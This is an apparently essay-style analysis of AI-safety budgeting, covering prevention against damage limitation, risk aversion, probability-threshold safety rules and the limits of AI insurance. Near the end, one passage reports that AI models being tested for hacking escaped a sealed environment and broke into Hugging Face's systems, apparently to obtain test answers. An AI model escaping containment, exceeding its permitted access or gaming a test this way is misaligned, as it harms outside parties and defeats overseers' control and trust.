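So far we have assumed that the planner knows what the money will buy, but with AI, the planner may not know whether a prevention method will work at all on the systems that matter most.

Suppose the planner must spend the invented $10 million budget before learning whether prevention works. There is a 50 percent chance that it works as described and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing. The rule still applies, with p(x) replaced by its average over the two cases, 0.5 × 0.10/(1 + x) + 0.5 × 0.10. The best split is now about $2.6 million for prevention and $7.4 million for damage limitation, nearly the reverse of the earlier one.

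| Prevention | Damage limitation | Expected loss if prevention works | Expected loss if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 34.6 | 22.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.25 | 50 | 28.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.1 | 100 | 54.5 |

This planner is still risk-neutral but has a reason to diversify. Damage limitation is worth most when prevention has failed, because the chance of a loss is then still 10 percent.

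Uncertainty about whether a measure will work can make it better to split the budget than to spend it all on one approach. In the case where each million spent on prevention removed 20 percent of the remaining probability of failure and each million spent on damage limitation removed 10 percent of the remaining loss, it was best to spend everything on prevention. If there is a one-in-five chance that prevention does nothing, the best split is about $6.7 million for prevention and $3.3 million for damage limitation. The expected loss is then $26.8 million, compared with $28.6 million for prevention alone.

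The planner shouldn't fund everything that might work, though. With the curves in the table, the planner should spend only about $500,000 on prevention if it has a 10 percent chance of working, and nothing if the chance is below about 4.5 percent.

If the planner can spend the money in stages, testing whether prevention works may be better than hedging by splitting the whole budget at the start. Suppose a reliable test costs $1 million. The planner then divides the remaining $9 million between the two activities if prevention works, and puts it all into damage limitation if it doesn't. The average expected loss falls to $19.4 million, from $22.0 million for the best split without a test. Testing first helps only if the result comes in time to redirect the money, and if a method that passes the test also works in the real emergency.

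Sometimes the unknown is the price of success. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* analyses problems that are completely solved once people have spent some amount D and not solved at all before then, like the $8 million alignment method. If nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten, the all-or-nothing jump turns into a smooth curve of expected progress. Suppose D lies somewhere between a and b, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to reach it. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

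ln(z/a)/ln(b/a)

If a project could cost anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion, each doubling of its budget adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Starting such a project can make sense even without enough money to be sure of finishing it, but it never makes sense to provide only half the money for a method known to cost $8 million.

### Whether neglect is a reason to spend

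Some arguments for spending more on damage limitation are based on how little attention it gets. Ross Gruetzemacher writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a funding gap, with known investments in resilience still limited relative to the potential scale of the risks.

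Neither observation shows that money should move from prevention to damage limitation. The scale of the risk affects how large the whole budget should be, but not how the planner should divide it. The international report attributes the gap partly to developers bearing only some of the potential losses, which would also weaken their incentive to prevent disasters. Gruetzemacher's claim is about publications, which are at best a rough guide to spending. He also lists several recent frameworks for responding to a loss of control, with the most relevant work coming from the past year.

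An activity can also get less money without being neglected, because the best split gives it less. In the first worked example, damage limitation gets $3 million and prevention gets $7 million. Moving another $1 million from prevention to damage limitation would raise the expected loss from $6.25 million to $6.39 million.

There is a better argument for neglected work, and it comes from the logarithmic curve. If a problem has absorbed z dollars without success, Global Priorities Project puts the chance that the next dollar solves it at

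1/(z × (ln b − ln z))

With the same range of $1 million to $10 billion, another million has about a 1.4 percent chance of success after $10 million of failed work, and about a 0.04 percent chance after $1 billion. The next million is therefore about 33 times as well spent on the problem that has received a hundredth of the funding. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the argument from one problem to a whole field of problems.

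But the comparison assumes that the two problems matter equally and are equally likely to be solvable. In a comment under the Global Priorities Project article, its author says that the value of working on a problem should be multiplied by the probability that it is solvable at all. If the neglected problem is less than about 3 percent as likely to be solvable as the crowded one, its 33-fold advantage disappears. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on why nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. He said these completely neglected problems were not important "because we do not have an attack."

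The argument also depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy has said it tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. On that assumption, the next dollar in an area with ten times the funding does a tenth as much good, other things being equal. But in 2021 Open Philanthropy used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly, with an exponent of 0.375, for GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. On that curve, the next dollar in the better-funded area does 42 percent as much good. The post suggests that the logarithmic curve may have been chosen mainly for mathematical convenience.

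If returns are linear, past spending doesn't change how much the next dollar achieves until the job is finished. The 100x article gives the example of clearing a huge pile of trash from a backyard. Food reserves and extra backup sites may be closer to this than to a research problem, since people know how to build them and roughly what each one costs. The logarithmic argument was made for problems of unknown difficulty, so it fits neglected alignment research better than stockpiling. Some work has a large fixed cost before it can achieve anything, so the first dollars are the least useful.

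Gruetzemacher also favours resilience because work on it can begin immediately, without a slowdown in AI development or a solution to alignment. This is a stronger argument than neglect because it bears on whether the money can achieve anything. To set a budget share, a planner would still have to estimate what fraction of the loss each dollar spent on resilience would remove, and compare that with the fraction of the probability of failure the same dollar would remove if spent on prevention.

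## Why risk aversion favours damage limitation more reliably than prevention

A planner who minimizes expected loss values a 2 percent cut in a failure's probability as much as a 2 percent cut in its size, but a risk-averse planner does not. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) presented a model in which greater risk aversion raises the best amount of damage limitation but may raise or lower the best amount of prevention. *Economics Letters* published their note in 1985, and economists spent the next two decades trying to explain the result.

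### How the worst outcome gets worse

Suppose the owner of a small company has $10 million, all of it in the business, and an AI agent has a 20 percent chance of causing a $9 million loss. The owner has logarithmic utility, so with wealth measured in millions of dollars, the expected utility is 0.2 ln 1 + 0.8 ln 10, or 1.842.

A vendor offers to retrain the agent for $900,000, which would halve the probability of the loss. The price is fair because it equals the fall in expected loss, so a risk-neutral owner would be indifferent. The risk-averse owner should refuse. Paying would leave the owner with $9.1 million if the agent works and $100,000 if it fails, lowering expected utility to 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 9.1, or 1.757.

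For the same $900,000, the owner could instead buy backups that halve the loss to $4.5 million. The chance of failure stays at 20 percent, but a failure now leaves the owner with $4.6 million rather than $1 million. Expected utility rises to 2.072.

The retraining fails the test because the owner pays for it in the bad state too. The lower probability of failure raises expected utility by 0.230. But if the agent still fails, the fee reduces the owner's remaining wealth from $1 million to $100,000, and a 10 percent chance of that lowers expected utility by 0.230. These effects cancel exactly, so the owner is worse off overall by the expected utility lost to the fee in the good state.

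Prevention becomes worthwhile if the loss is slightly smaller. If the agent would destroy $8 million, the fair price of halving the probability of failure is $800,000, and a failure after paying leaves $1.2 million. Prevention then raises expected utility from 1.981 to 2.016, but damage limitation raises it more, to 2.105.

The conditions for the best level of spending show why the two activities differ. For damage limitation, the owner should keep spending until

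(−L′(y) − 1) × p × u′(bad) = (1 − p) × u′(good)

The left side is the last dollar's net benefit in the bad state, and the right side is its cost in the good state. Greater risk aversion makes money more valuable in the bad state relative to the good state. That raises only the left side, so the owner spends more. In Ehrlich and Becker's condition for prevention, however, u′(bad) is part of the cost. Greater risk aversion widens the gap in utility between the two states, which is a reason to prevent the loss, but it also makes the dollar spent on prevention more valuable to the owner if the loss happens anyway.

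The difference appears in the most an owner would pay for each measure when the loss is the original $9 million. The table's rows run from the least to the most risk-averse owner.

| Owner's utility | Most the owner would pay to halve the probability | Most the owner would pay to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $0.90 million | $0.90 million |
| Square root of wealth | $0.95 million | $1.51 million |
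| Logarithm of wealth | $0.79 million | $2.44 million |
| Minus one divided by wealth | $0.46 million | $4.11 million |

As an owner becomes more risk-averse, the amount they would pay for damage limitation keeps rising. The amount they would pay for prevention rises a little, then falls to about half of what a risk-neutral owner would pay.

### The role of prudence

Dionne and Eeckhoudt illustrated their result with quadratic utility, for which only the average and variance of wealth matter. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, a history of this research, report that in this example risk aversion raises prevention if and only if the probability of loss is below one half. A loss of size L with probability p has variance p(1 − p)L², which is largest when p is one half, so below one half, lowering the probability also lowers the variance.

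By this test the company's owner should have bought the retraining, because it would have left average wealth unchanged at $8.2 million and cut the variance by 44 percent. Someone with quadratic utility would have bought it, so the owner's refusal must come from something the variance doesn't capture.

Briys and Schlesinger identified part of the reason in 1990. According to Gollier and colleagues, they showed that more prevention neither contracts nor spreads out the distribution of final wealth around its average. Every risk-averse person would welcome a contraction and dislike a spread, but retraining has elements of both. It makes the good outcome more likely but lowers the bad outcome from $1 million to $100,000. Backups at a fair price bring the two outcomes closer together, so every risk-averse owner would want them.

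People who are equally averse to variance can still disagree about a change like the retraining because they differ in prudence. The economist Miles Kimball introduced this term in 1990 for a positive third derivative of the utility function (u‴ > 0), which means that the value of an extra dollar falls quickly when a person is poor and more slowly as they get richer. Logarithmic utility has this property, but quadratic utility doesn't because its third derivative is zero.

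In 1970, James Mao devised two lotteries that separate prudence from ordinary risk aversion. Lottery A pays 3 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise. Lottery B pays 2 with probability three quarters and 0 otherwise. Both have an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. Moving from A to B is like buying prevention, since the better outcome becomes three times as likely and both outcomes fall by 1. A prudent person prefers A. Mao put these lotteries to professional risk managers, and Gollier and colleagues report that most disliked the downside risk in B.

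Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, showed that if a risk-neutral person's best level of prevention leaves the probability of loss at exactly one half, every prudent person should spend less than that on prevention and every imprudent person should spend more. They conclude that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies". This sounds odd because in everyday speech a prudent person takes precautions. Gollier and colleagues compare prevention to a raffle ticket, which improves the chance of a good outcome but is money wasted if the ticket loses.

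A little evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Prudence and Prevention*, Mayrhofer and Schmitz compared measures of prudence with people's use of flu vaccination, which they count as prevention, and mammograms, which they count as damage limitation. They found a significant negative effect of prudence among people over 60, whom they treat as a high-risk group. But older people's health choices are a weak guide to how an AI company would spend its safety budget, and the theory makes a different prediction when the danger is less likely.

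### Small probabilities and early payments

Few AI developers think they have a 50 percent chance of disaster this year. When the probability is below one half, aversion to variance favours prevention and prudence opposes it, so the answer depends on which is stronger. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, found a condition under which risk-averse people spend more on prevention than a risk-neutral person would. For logarithmic utility it simplifies to

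L ≤ (1 − 2p) × w

where p is the probability of loss after the risk-neutral person's best level of prevention, and w is what that person has left if no loss occurs. With a 10 percent probability, the condition holds as long as the loss takes no more than 80 percent of w. With a 1 percent probability, it holds for losses of up to 98 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so risk aversion may raise prevention for even larger losses.

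This considerably limits how far Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result applies to everyday AI failures. If the owner of the $10 million company faces a 1 percent chance of losing $5 million, halving either the probability or the loss has a fair price of $25,000. With logarithmic utility, the owner would pay up to about $34,400 to halve the probability and $40,300 to halve the loss. Risk aversion raises the value of both here, but it adds more to damage limitation. It becomes a reason to spend less on prevention only when a failure would take nearly everything.

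The timing of the payment also matters. Developers may pay for alignment research years before the failure it is meant to prevent. Suppose the company's owner has $10 million to spend in each of two years, pays $900,000 for retraining in the first, and faces the 20 percent chance of a $9 million loss in the second. The fee lowers utility by 0.094 in the first year, and the lower probability of failure raises expected utility by 0.230 in the second. The owner should buy the retraining after all, because the fee comes out of the first year's money and a failure in the second year still leaves the full $1 million.

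Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, found that prudence raises prevention in this kind of setting, the opposite of the one-period result. But this reversal depends on the owner being unable to save. An owner who could save the $900,000 would still have it in the second year, when it might be needed. Peter (2017) added saving to the model and got the one-period result again.

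Huber (2022), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, notes that in the usual two-period model, a more sharply curved utility function makes people more averse to risk but also keener to spend evenly over time, even when nothing is uncertain. Huber held the second preference fixed and changed only the first. Greater risk aversion then always raised damage limitation, and it raised prevention if the probability of loss was small enough, whether or not people could save. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's contrast therefore still holds with two periods. For an AI developer, it matters whether money spent on prevention this year would otherwise have been available in an emergency. If it would have gone on marketing, spending it on prevention doesn't make the emergency worse.

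### Risk limits in place of utility

Companies rarely write down a utility function. Banks and insurers often use a risk measure instead, a single figure for how bad losses could be. Value-at-Risk is the smallest amount that the loss will stay at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. Tail Value-at-Risk is the average loss in the remaining worst cases, here 1 percent.

If an AI company has a 0.8 percent chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing, its 99 percent Value-at-Risk is zero, because it loses nothing in 99.2 percent of cases. The figure would still be zero if the possible loss were $100 billion. The Tail Value-at-Risk, which is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases, would rise from $800 million to $80 billion, because the company suffers the loss in four fifths of those cases.

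Chong studied a buyer who minimizes the cost of safety measures plus one of these two figures. For a loss of a single size, with α as the confidence level, they are

- Value-at-Risk: 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and L otherwise
- Tail Value-at-Risk: L × p/(1 − α) if p ≤ 1 − α, and L otherwise

Under Value-at-Risk, the buyer never needs to combine prevention with damage limitation, even if doing both together would be cheaper. Once the probability of failure is down to 1 − α, the measured risk is zero, and further spending on either activity can't reduce it. If the probability stays above 1 − α, only damage limitation reduces the measured risk. The best plan is therefore to do nothing, to buy just enough prevention to reach the threshold, or to spend only on damage limitation.

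In Chong's numerical example, the buyer starts with a 30 percent chance of a loss of 1. At a 90 percent confidence level, the best plan is to cut the probability to exactly 10 percent and leave the loss at 1. At the stricter 95 percent level, cutting the probability to 5 percent costs too much, so the buyer gives up on prevention and instead reduces the loss to 0.93. The probability stays at 30 percent, three times as high as at the 90 percent level.

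Tail Value-at-Risk can make both activities worthwhile, because below the threshold it multiplies the probability by the loss. At a 70 percent confidence level, the buyer cuts the probability to about 24 percent and the loss to 0.98 if prevention and damage limitation raise each other's cost. If they lower each other's cost, the probability is about the same but the loss falls to 0.94.

Tail Value-at-Risk also has a blind spot. When the probability of loss exceeds 1 − α, every case in the tail is a loss, so the average is L. Prevention that leaves the probability above that level therefore does not lower the measure. In Chong's example the probability cannot be reduced below 5 percent, so at a 99 percent confidence level the best plan is damage limitation alone. Widening the tail corrects this. If the tail includes every outcome, the measure becomes the expected loss, pL.

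### Safety rules that limit only probability

A safety rule that requires developers to keep the probability of a disaster below a threshold has the same weakness as Value-at-Risk. Gollier and colleagues trace the idea of ignoring sufficiently unlikely outcomes to an eighteenth-century debate about a gambling paradox, and note that it returned in the twentieth century as "acceptable risk", for example a risk of death below one in a million.

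A probability threshold makes sense for one person's risk of death because the loss has only one size, but AI disasters could vary in size. Suppose a regulator defines a disaster as damage above $1 billion and requires each developer to keep its annual probability below 1 in 10,000. A developer currently has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $30 million a year. It could comply by cutting the probability to just under the limit, which would lower the expected loss to about $10 million. Or it could build containment that holds the damage to $2 billion, which would lower the expected loss to $600,000. Containment would reduce the expected loss far more, but the developer would still break the rule because it would still have a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

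Once the developer complies, the rule gives it no reason to reduce the damage further. It could even comply by making failures rarer but worse, for example by moving all its customers to one heavily protected system. If that cut the probability from 3 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 but made the possible damage ten times as large, the developer would start complying with the rule even though the expected loss had more than tripled.

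The severity of this problem depends on how the regulator defines the disaster. If containment held the damage to $900 million, it would count as preventing a disaster and the developer would pass, but reducing the damage only to $1.1 billion would earn no credit. If the disaster is human extinction, as in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, the loss is fixed, so a limit on its probability leaves out much less.

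A regulator could avoid the worst of this by setting several limits, such as for damage above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, with a lower permitted probability for each larger loss. Containing a $100 billion disaster to $2 billion would then help a developer meet the limits at $10 billion and $100 billion. Another option is to limit the average loss across the worst outcomes. Both approaches require estimates of how large a disaster would be as well as how likely it is, and there is little experience with AI to base either estimate on. A single threshold is easier to write and check, but a regulator that uses one should regulate severity separately, for example by requiring tested containment and recovery plans.

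### Whose risk aversion

All of this assumes that whoever is spending the money ought to be risk-averse. That is plausible for an owner with everything invested in one company, but much less so for a large listed company whose shareholders each own a little of many businesses. An investor with equal stakes in 100 companies loses only 0.9 percent of their portfolio if one company loses 90 percent of its value. Such shareholders would generally want each company to minimize its expected loss plus the cost of safety. But if many companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, holding shares in all of them offers little protection, and the investor has reason to be risk-averse.

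A government can spread losses across its citizens in a similar way. A $1 billion loss shared equally among 340 million Americans is about $3 each, and a risk-averse person is almost risk-neutral about sums that small. This doesn't hold for a loss that takes a third of national income, or one that falls mainly on a single city. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, point out that an entire country usually can't buy market insurance. A state that wants more resources in the bad outcome therefore mostly has to provide them itself, which strengthens the case for reserves and recovery plans.

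Humanity as a whole has nobody to share its losses with, so it should probably be risk-averse about money. It is less clear that it should be risk-averse about lives. An extra dollar means less to someone who already has many, but a person's life isn't worth less because many other people are alive. Someone who only counts expected deaths would be indifferent between halving the probability of a disaster that kills 10 million people and halving the number it kills. They would still have a reason to prefer the smaller disaster if they also considered its later effects, since survivors depend on one another and enough deaths could cause hospitals, food supplies and governments to fail. People who disagree about risk aversion could all accept this reason, because it concerns how harm accumulates.

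The case against prevention also assumes that money still has value after the loss. If nobody is left to spend it, having spent money on prevention doesn't make the loss any worse, and greater risk aversion becomes a reason to spend more on prevention.

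## Insurance and why it stops short of the largest AI losses

The company owner who turned down the retraining might have bought insurance instead. The owner has $10 million and faces a 20 percent chance that an AI agent will destroy $9 million of it. A fair policy for the whole loss costs $1.8 million and leaves the owner with $8.2 million whether or not the agent fails. With logarithmic utility, the owner would prefer this policy to either the retraining or the backups at $900,000.

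Insurance also changes what the retraining and the backups are worth. Either one halves the insurer's expected payout. If the insurer passes the saving on, the premium falls by $900,000, which is the most an insured owner would pay for either measure.

| Owner's insurance | Most the owner would pay to halve the probability | Most the owner would pay to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.79 million | $2.44 million |
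| Full, premium reflects precautions | $0.90 million | $0.90 million |
| Full, fixed premium | Nothing | Nothing |

The top two rows illustrate what Ehrlich and Becker found in 1972. Market insurance is a substitute for damage limitation. Both leave the owner richer after a failure, so an owner who has one needs less of the other. But insurance can be a complement to prevention. The uninsured owner didn't pay for retraining because a failure afterward would have been ruinous, and insurance removes that fear. If the retraining cost $800,000, an uninsured owner would refuse it, while an insured one would buy it and come out $100,000 ahead.

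Insurance doesn't always encourage prevention. The less cautious owner in the last section, whose utility was the square root of wealth, would pay $0.95 million for prevention without insurance and slightly less with full cover. The substitution between insurance and damage limitation is more dependable, though people may act on it less than they should. Li and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Pannequin and others in which participants traded one for the other, but by less than the theory predicts.

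### When the insurer can't see the precautions

A fully insured firm whose insurer can observe its spending on prevention, x, pays a fair premium of p(x)L. Its total bill is

x + p(x)L

This is lowest when −p′(x)L = 1, meaning that the last dollar of prevention reduces expected loss by one dollar. A risk-neutral firm that bore the whole loss would choose the same x. But if the insurer can't observe x, it has to charge a fixed premium P. The firm then pays x + P, which is lowest when x is zero. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss.

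Suppose a failure would cost a firm $90 million and its probability is 0.10/(1 + x), where x is the firm's spending on prevention in millions of dollars. If the insurer can see x, the firm spends $2 million, the probability falls to 3.3 percent and the premium is $3 million, for a total of $5 million. If the insurer can't see x, the firm spends nothing and the probability stays at 10 percent. The insurer expects this and charges $9 million. The firm would promise to spend the $2 million in return for the lower premium, but the insurer couldn't enforce the promise. Moral hazard therefore costs the firm itself $4 million.

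Insurers respond by leaving some of the loss with the customer. A risk-neutral firm that bears a quarter of the damage will spend $500,000 on prevention, which lowers the probability to 6.7 percent. But the firm is partly uninsured and still takes too little care. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for a buyer who minimizes a risk measure instead of maximizing utility. Insurance and prevention were complements when the insurer could observe the buyer's effort and substitutes when it couldn't.

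The same problem affects damage limitation, since a firm with full cover and a fixed premium has no financial reason to keep backups. To base the price of AI cover on a customer's precautions, an insurer would need to know which models the customer runs, what those models are allowed to change, and whether the backups work. Insurers seldom know this. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market found that they "are remote to insureds' use of AI", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

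### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can weaken firms' incentive to take care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that it can more than make up for this when firms were taking too little care to begin with. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research.

Trout gives several reasons why developers of the most advanced AI might take too little care. They are racing for market share, competitors benefit from any safety research they publish, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare dangers. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't customers, because those people can't press a company to be safer by taking their business elsewhere.

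Whether insurers reduce harm depends on how the market works. They put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best record. Fierce competition can discourage insurers from reducing harm, because an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a cheaper rival.

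The effect of insurance also depends on liability law. An insurer can reduce claims by making accidents rarer or by helping clients avoid liability for them. Trout favours strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence, because it leaves fewer legal ways to avoid liability. A company that faces no liability has little reason to buy liability cover, so Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance alone would not make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

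Insurers' record in other fields gives some reason to hope that they can make AI safer. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which certified electrical products, and in 1959 an institute that rated cars' crash protection. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that after the law made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers put inspectors and safety engineers to work, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

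It's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to insurers. Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90 percent over the 20th century, but roads and medicine also improved. Trout cites some more informative studies. In one, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer. Studies of pollution suggest that insurance reduces catastrophic spills but sometimes increases small, frequent ones. Both findings fit the theory, since the insurers could see what the drivers were doing and had good reason to look closely at the risk of a large spill.

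### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect AI insurance to turn out like cyber insurance. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make computer systems safer.

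Insurers mostly assessed customers with questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers learned so little from the answers, most set premiums by revenue and industry. In the model above, such a premium doesn't depend on x. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

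*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff, notes that the lawyers whom insurers supply after a breach sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, because victims could use the record in court. Leaving this out may reduce what the insurer pays, but it prevents the insurer from learning which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more difficulty with AI, because there is little agreement on which precautions to require. They make an exception for accidents that are frequent and hard to hide, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

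In reply, Trout points out that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree that certain controls, including multi-factor authentication, should be required. Trout also argues that crude premiums have some value. If a company runs q agents, each with a probability p(x) of causing a loss L, its expected loss is q × p(x) × L. A premium that rises with q gives the company a reason to run fewer agents, even if the insurer knows nothing about x. That could slow reckless expansion, but it gives the company no reason to make any one agent safer.

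Both sides want companies to report more about AI incidents. The cyber record seems the better guide to ordinary business policies, where the insurer has thousands of customers and can't afford to inspect each one. Trout's conditions describe a market with a few large developers and one specialist insurer, which does not yet exist for AI.

### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Most business policies in force in 2026 date from before insurers thought much about generative AI, and many cover it by not mentioning it. Insurers call this silent cover. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report from AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, estimated that silent cover, which nobody had priced, accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

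Insurers have started to remove coverage for AI losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies, the basic policies that pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The exclusion took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, mostly using one of three ISO templates. On 23 April, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. In July, ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

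Some AI exclusions are very broad. One filed by W.R. Berkley applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. But an insurer with an approved exclusion doesn't have to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Exclusions may also be difficult to apply. Wolff notes in Tufts Now that it can be hard to prove whether AI played any part in a cyberattack.

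A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI:

- Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level.
- AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for users of services such as ChatGPT.
- Armilla covers errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC covers up to $50 million for customers whose agents pass an audit.
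- Testudo launched a policy for lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026.
- CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026.

These limits would cover a deleted database at most companies but not the liabilities of a leading AI developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims by authors.

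The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that the worry is overdone because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. They are probably right about routine losses, though CSIS points out that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. But time alone won't remove the obstacles to insuring the largest losses.

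### Why pooling fails

Insurers commonly use nine criteria, published in 1982 by the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner, to judge whether they can cover a risk. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, concluded that generative AI failed three of them outright. One was the maximum possible loss, because a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

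Pooling normally protects an insurer because one customer's bad year is another's good one. Suppose the insurer has n customers, the variance of each one's loss is σ², and the correlation between any two customers' losses is ρ. The variance of the total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per customer:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as the insurer adds customers. If ρ is positive, the second term still shrinks but the first stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

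An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million, which the insurer can plan for. If the correlation between any two customers' losses is 5 percent, the standard deviation is about $223 million. With a million customers and the same correlation, the standard deviation would still be more than twice the expected claims.

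A 1-in-2,000 chance each year that a shared model fails for every customer would be enough to produce a 5 percent correlation between their losses, even if all other losses were independent. In a year when the model failed, the insurer would owe $10 billion, a hundred times its expected claims. New customers who use the same model would only increase that amount. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

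The insurer could hold $10 billion in reserve, but its investors would want to be paid for putting that money at risk. If they wanted an extra 5 percent a year, the insurer would have to collect another $500 million in premiums. Each customer would then pay $60,000 for $1 million of cover, six times the expected loss. Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that catastrophic AI cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost a similar share of the policy limit, about 6 to 10 percent, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy.

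### Too little data and too little capital

An insurer also has to estimate p and L. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An average of such figures is little help in predicting the next claim, and the largest future losses may not resemble any of them.

Trout thinks the lack of data is a weaker objection than it sounds, because every new risk starts without any, and testers can attack a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very little experience to go on, but they estimated one serious incident in about every 400 years of a reactor's operation. This was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. But the insurers knew what kind of accident they were pricing, and Trout concedes that insurers do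 badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. CSIS reports that security officers have since been advised to check how their insurance policies define a "user", because a policy that limits the word to employees or contractors may not cover what a rogue agent does.

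Even a well-understood loss can be too large to insure. Trout found that the largest commercial policies run to a few billion dollars and that no company appears to have more than $20 billion in total coverage. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, which also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, which the industry could have absorbed. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than 14 times the insurers' surplus.

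### Developers who can't pay

Liability insurance is worth buying only if the buyer has something to lose. A company with assets A can't lose more than A, however much harm it does. If the harm L exceeds its assets, the company is judgment-proof and chooses its prevention spending x to minimize roughly x + p(x)A instead of x + p(x)L. If the company with the $90 million risk had assets of only $22.5 million, it would spend $500,000 on prevention instead of $2 million, the same amount as if it had insured three quarters of the loss with an insurer that couldn't see its precautions.

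Bankruptcy weakens the incentive for damage limitation even more. Containment that reduced the harm from $90 million to $45 million would save this firm nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Prevention would at least protect the $22.5 million. Trout mentions that prevention also costs a firm less than it seems, because victims would take the money in a bankruptcy if the firm had not spent it. This effect is small when a disaster is unlikely.

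Trout asks which developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while most of the startups could not. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could survive depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. The companies' finances have changed since then, but a claim in the trillions would bankrupt any of them.

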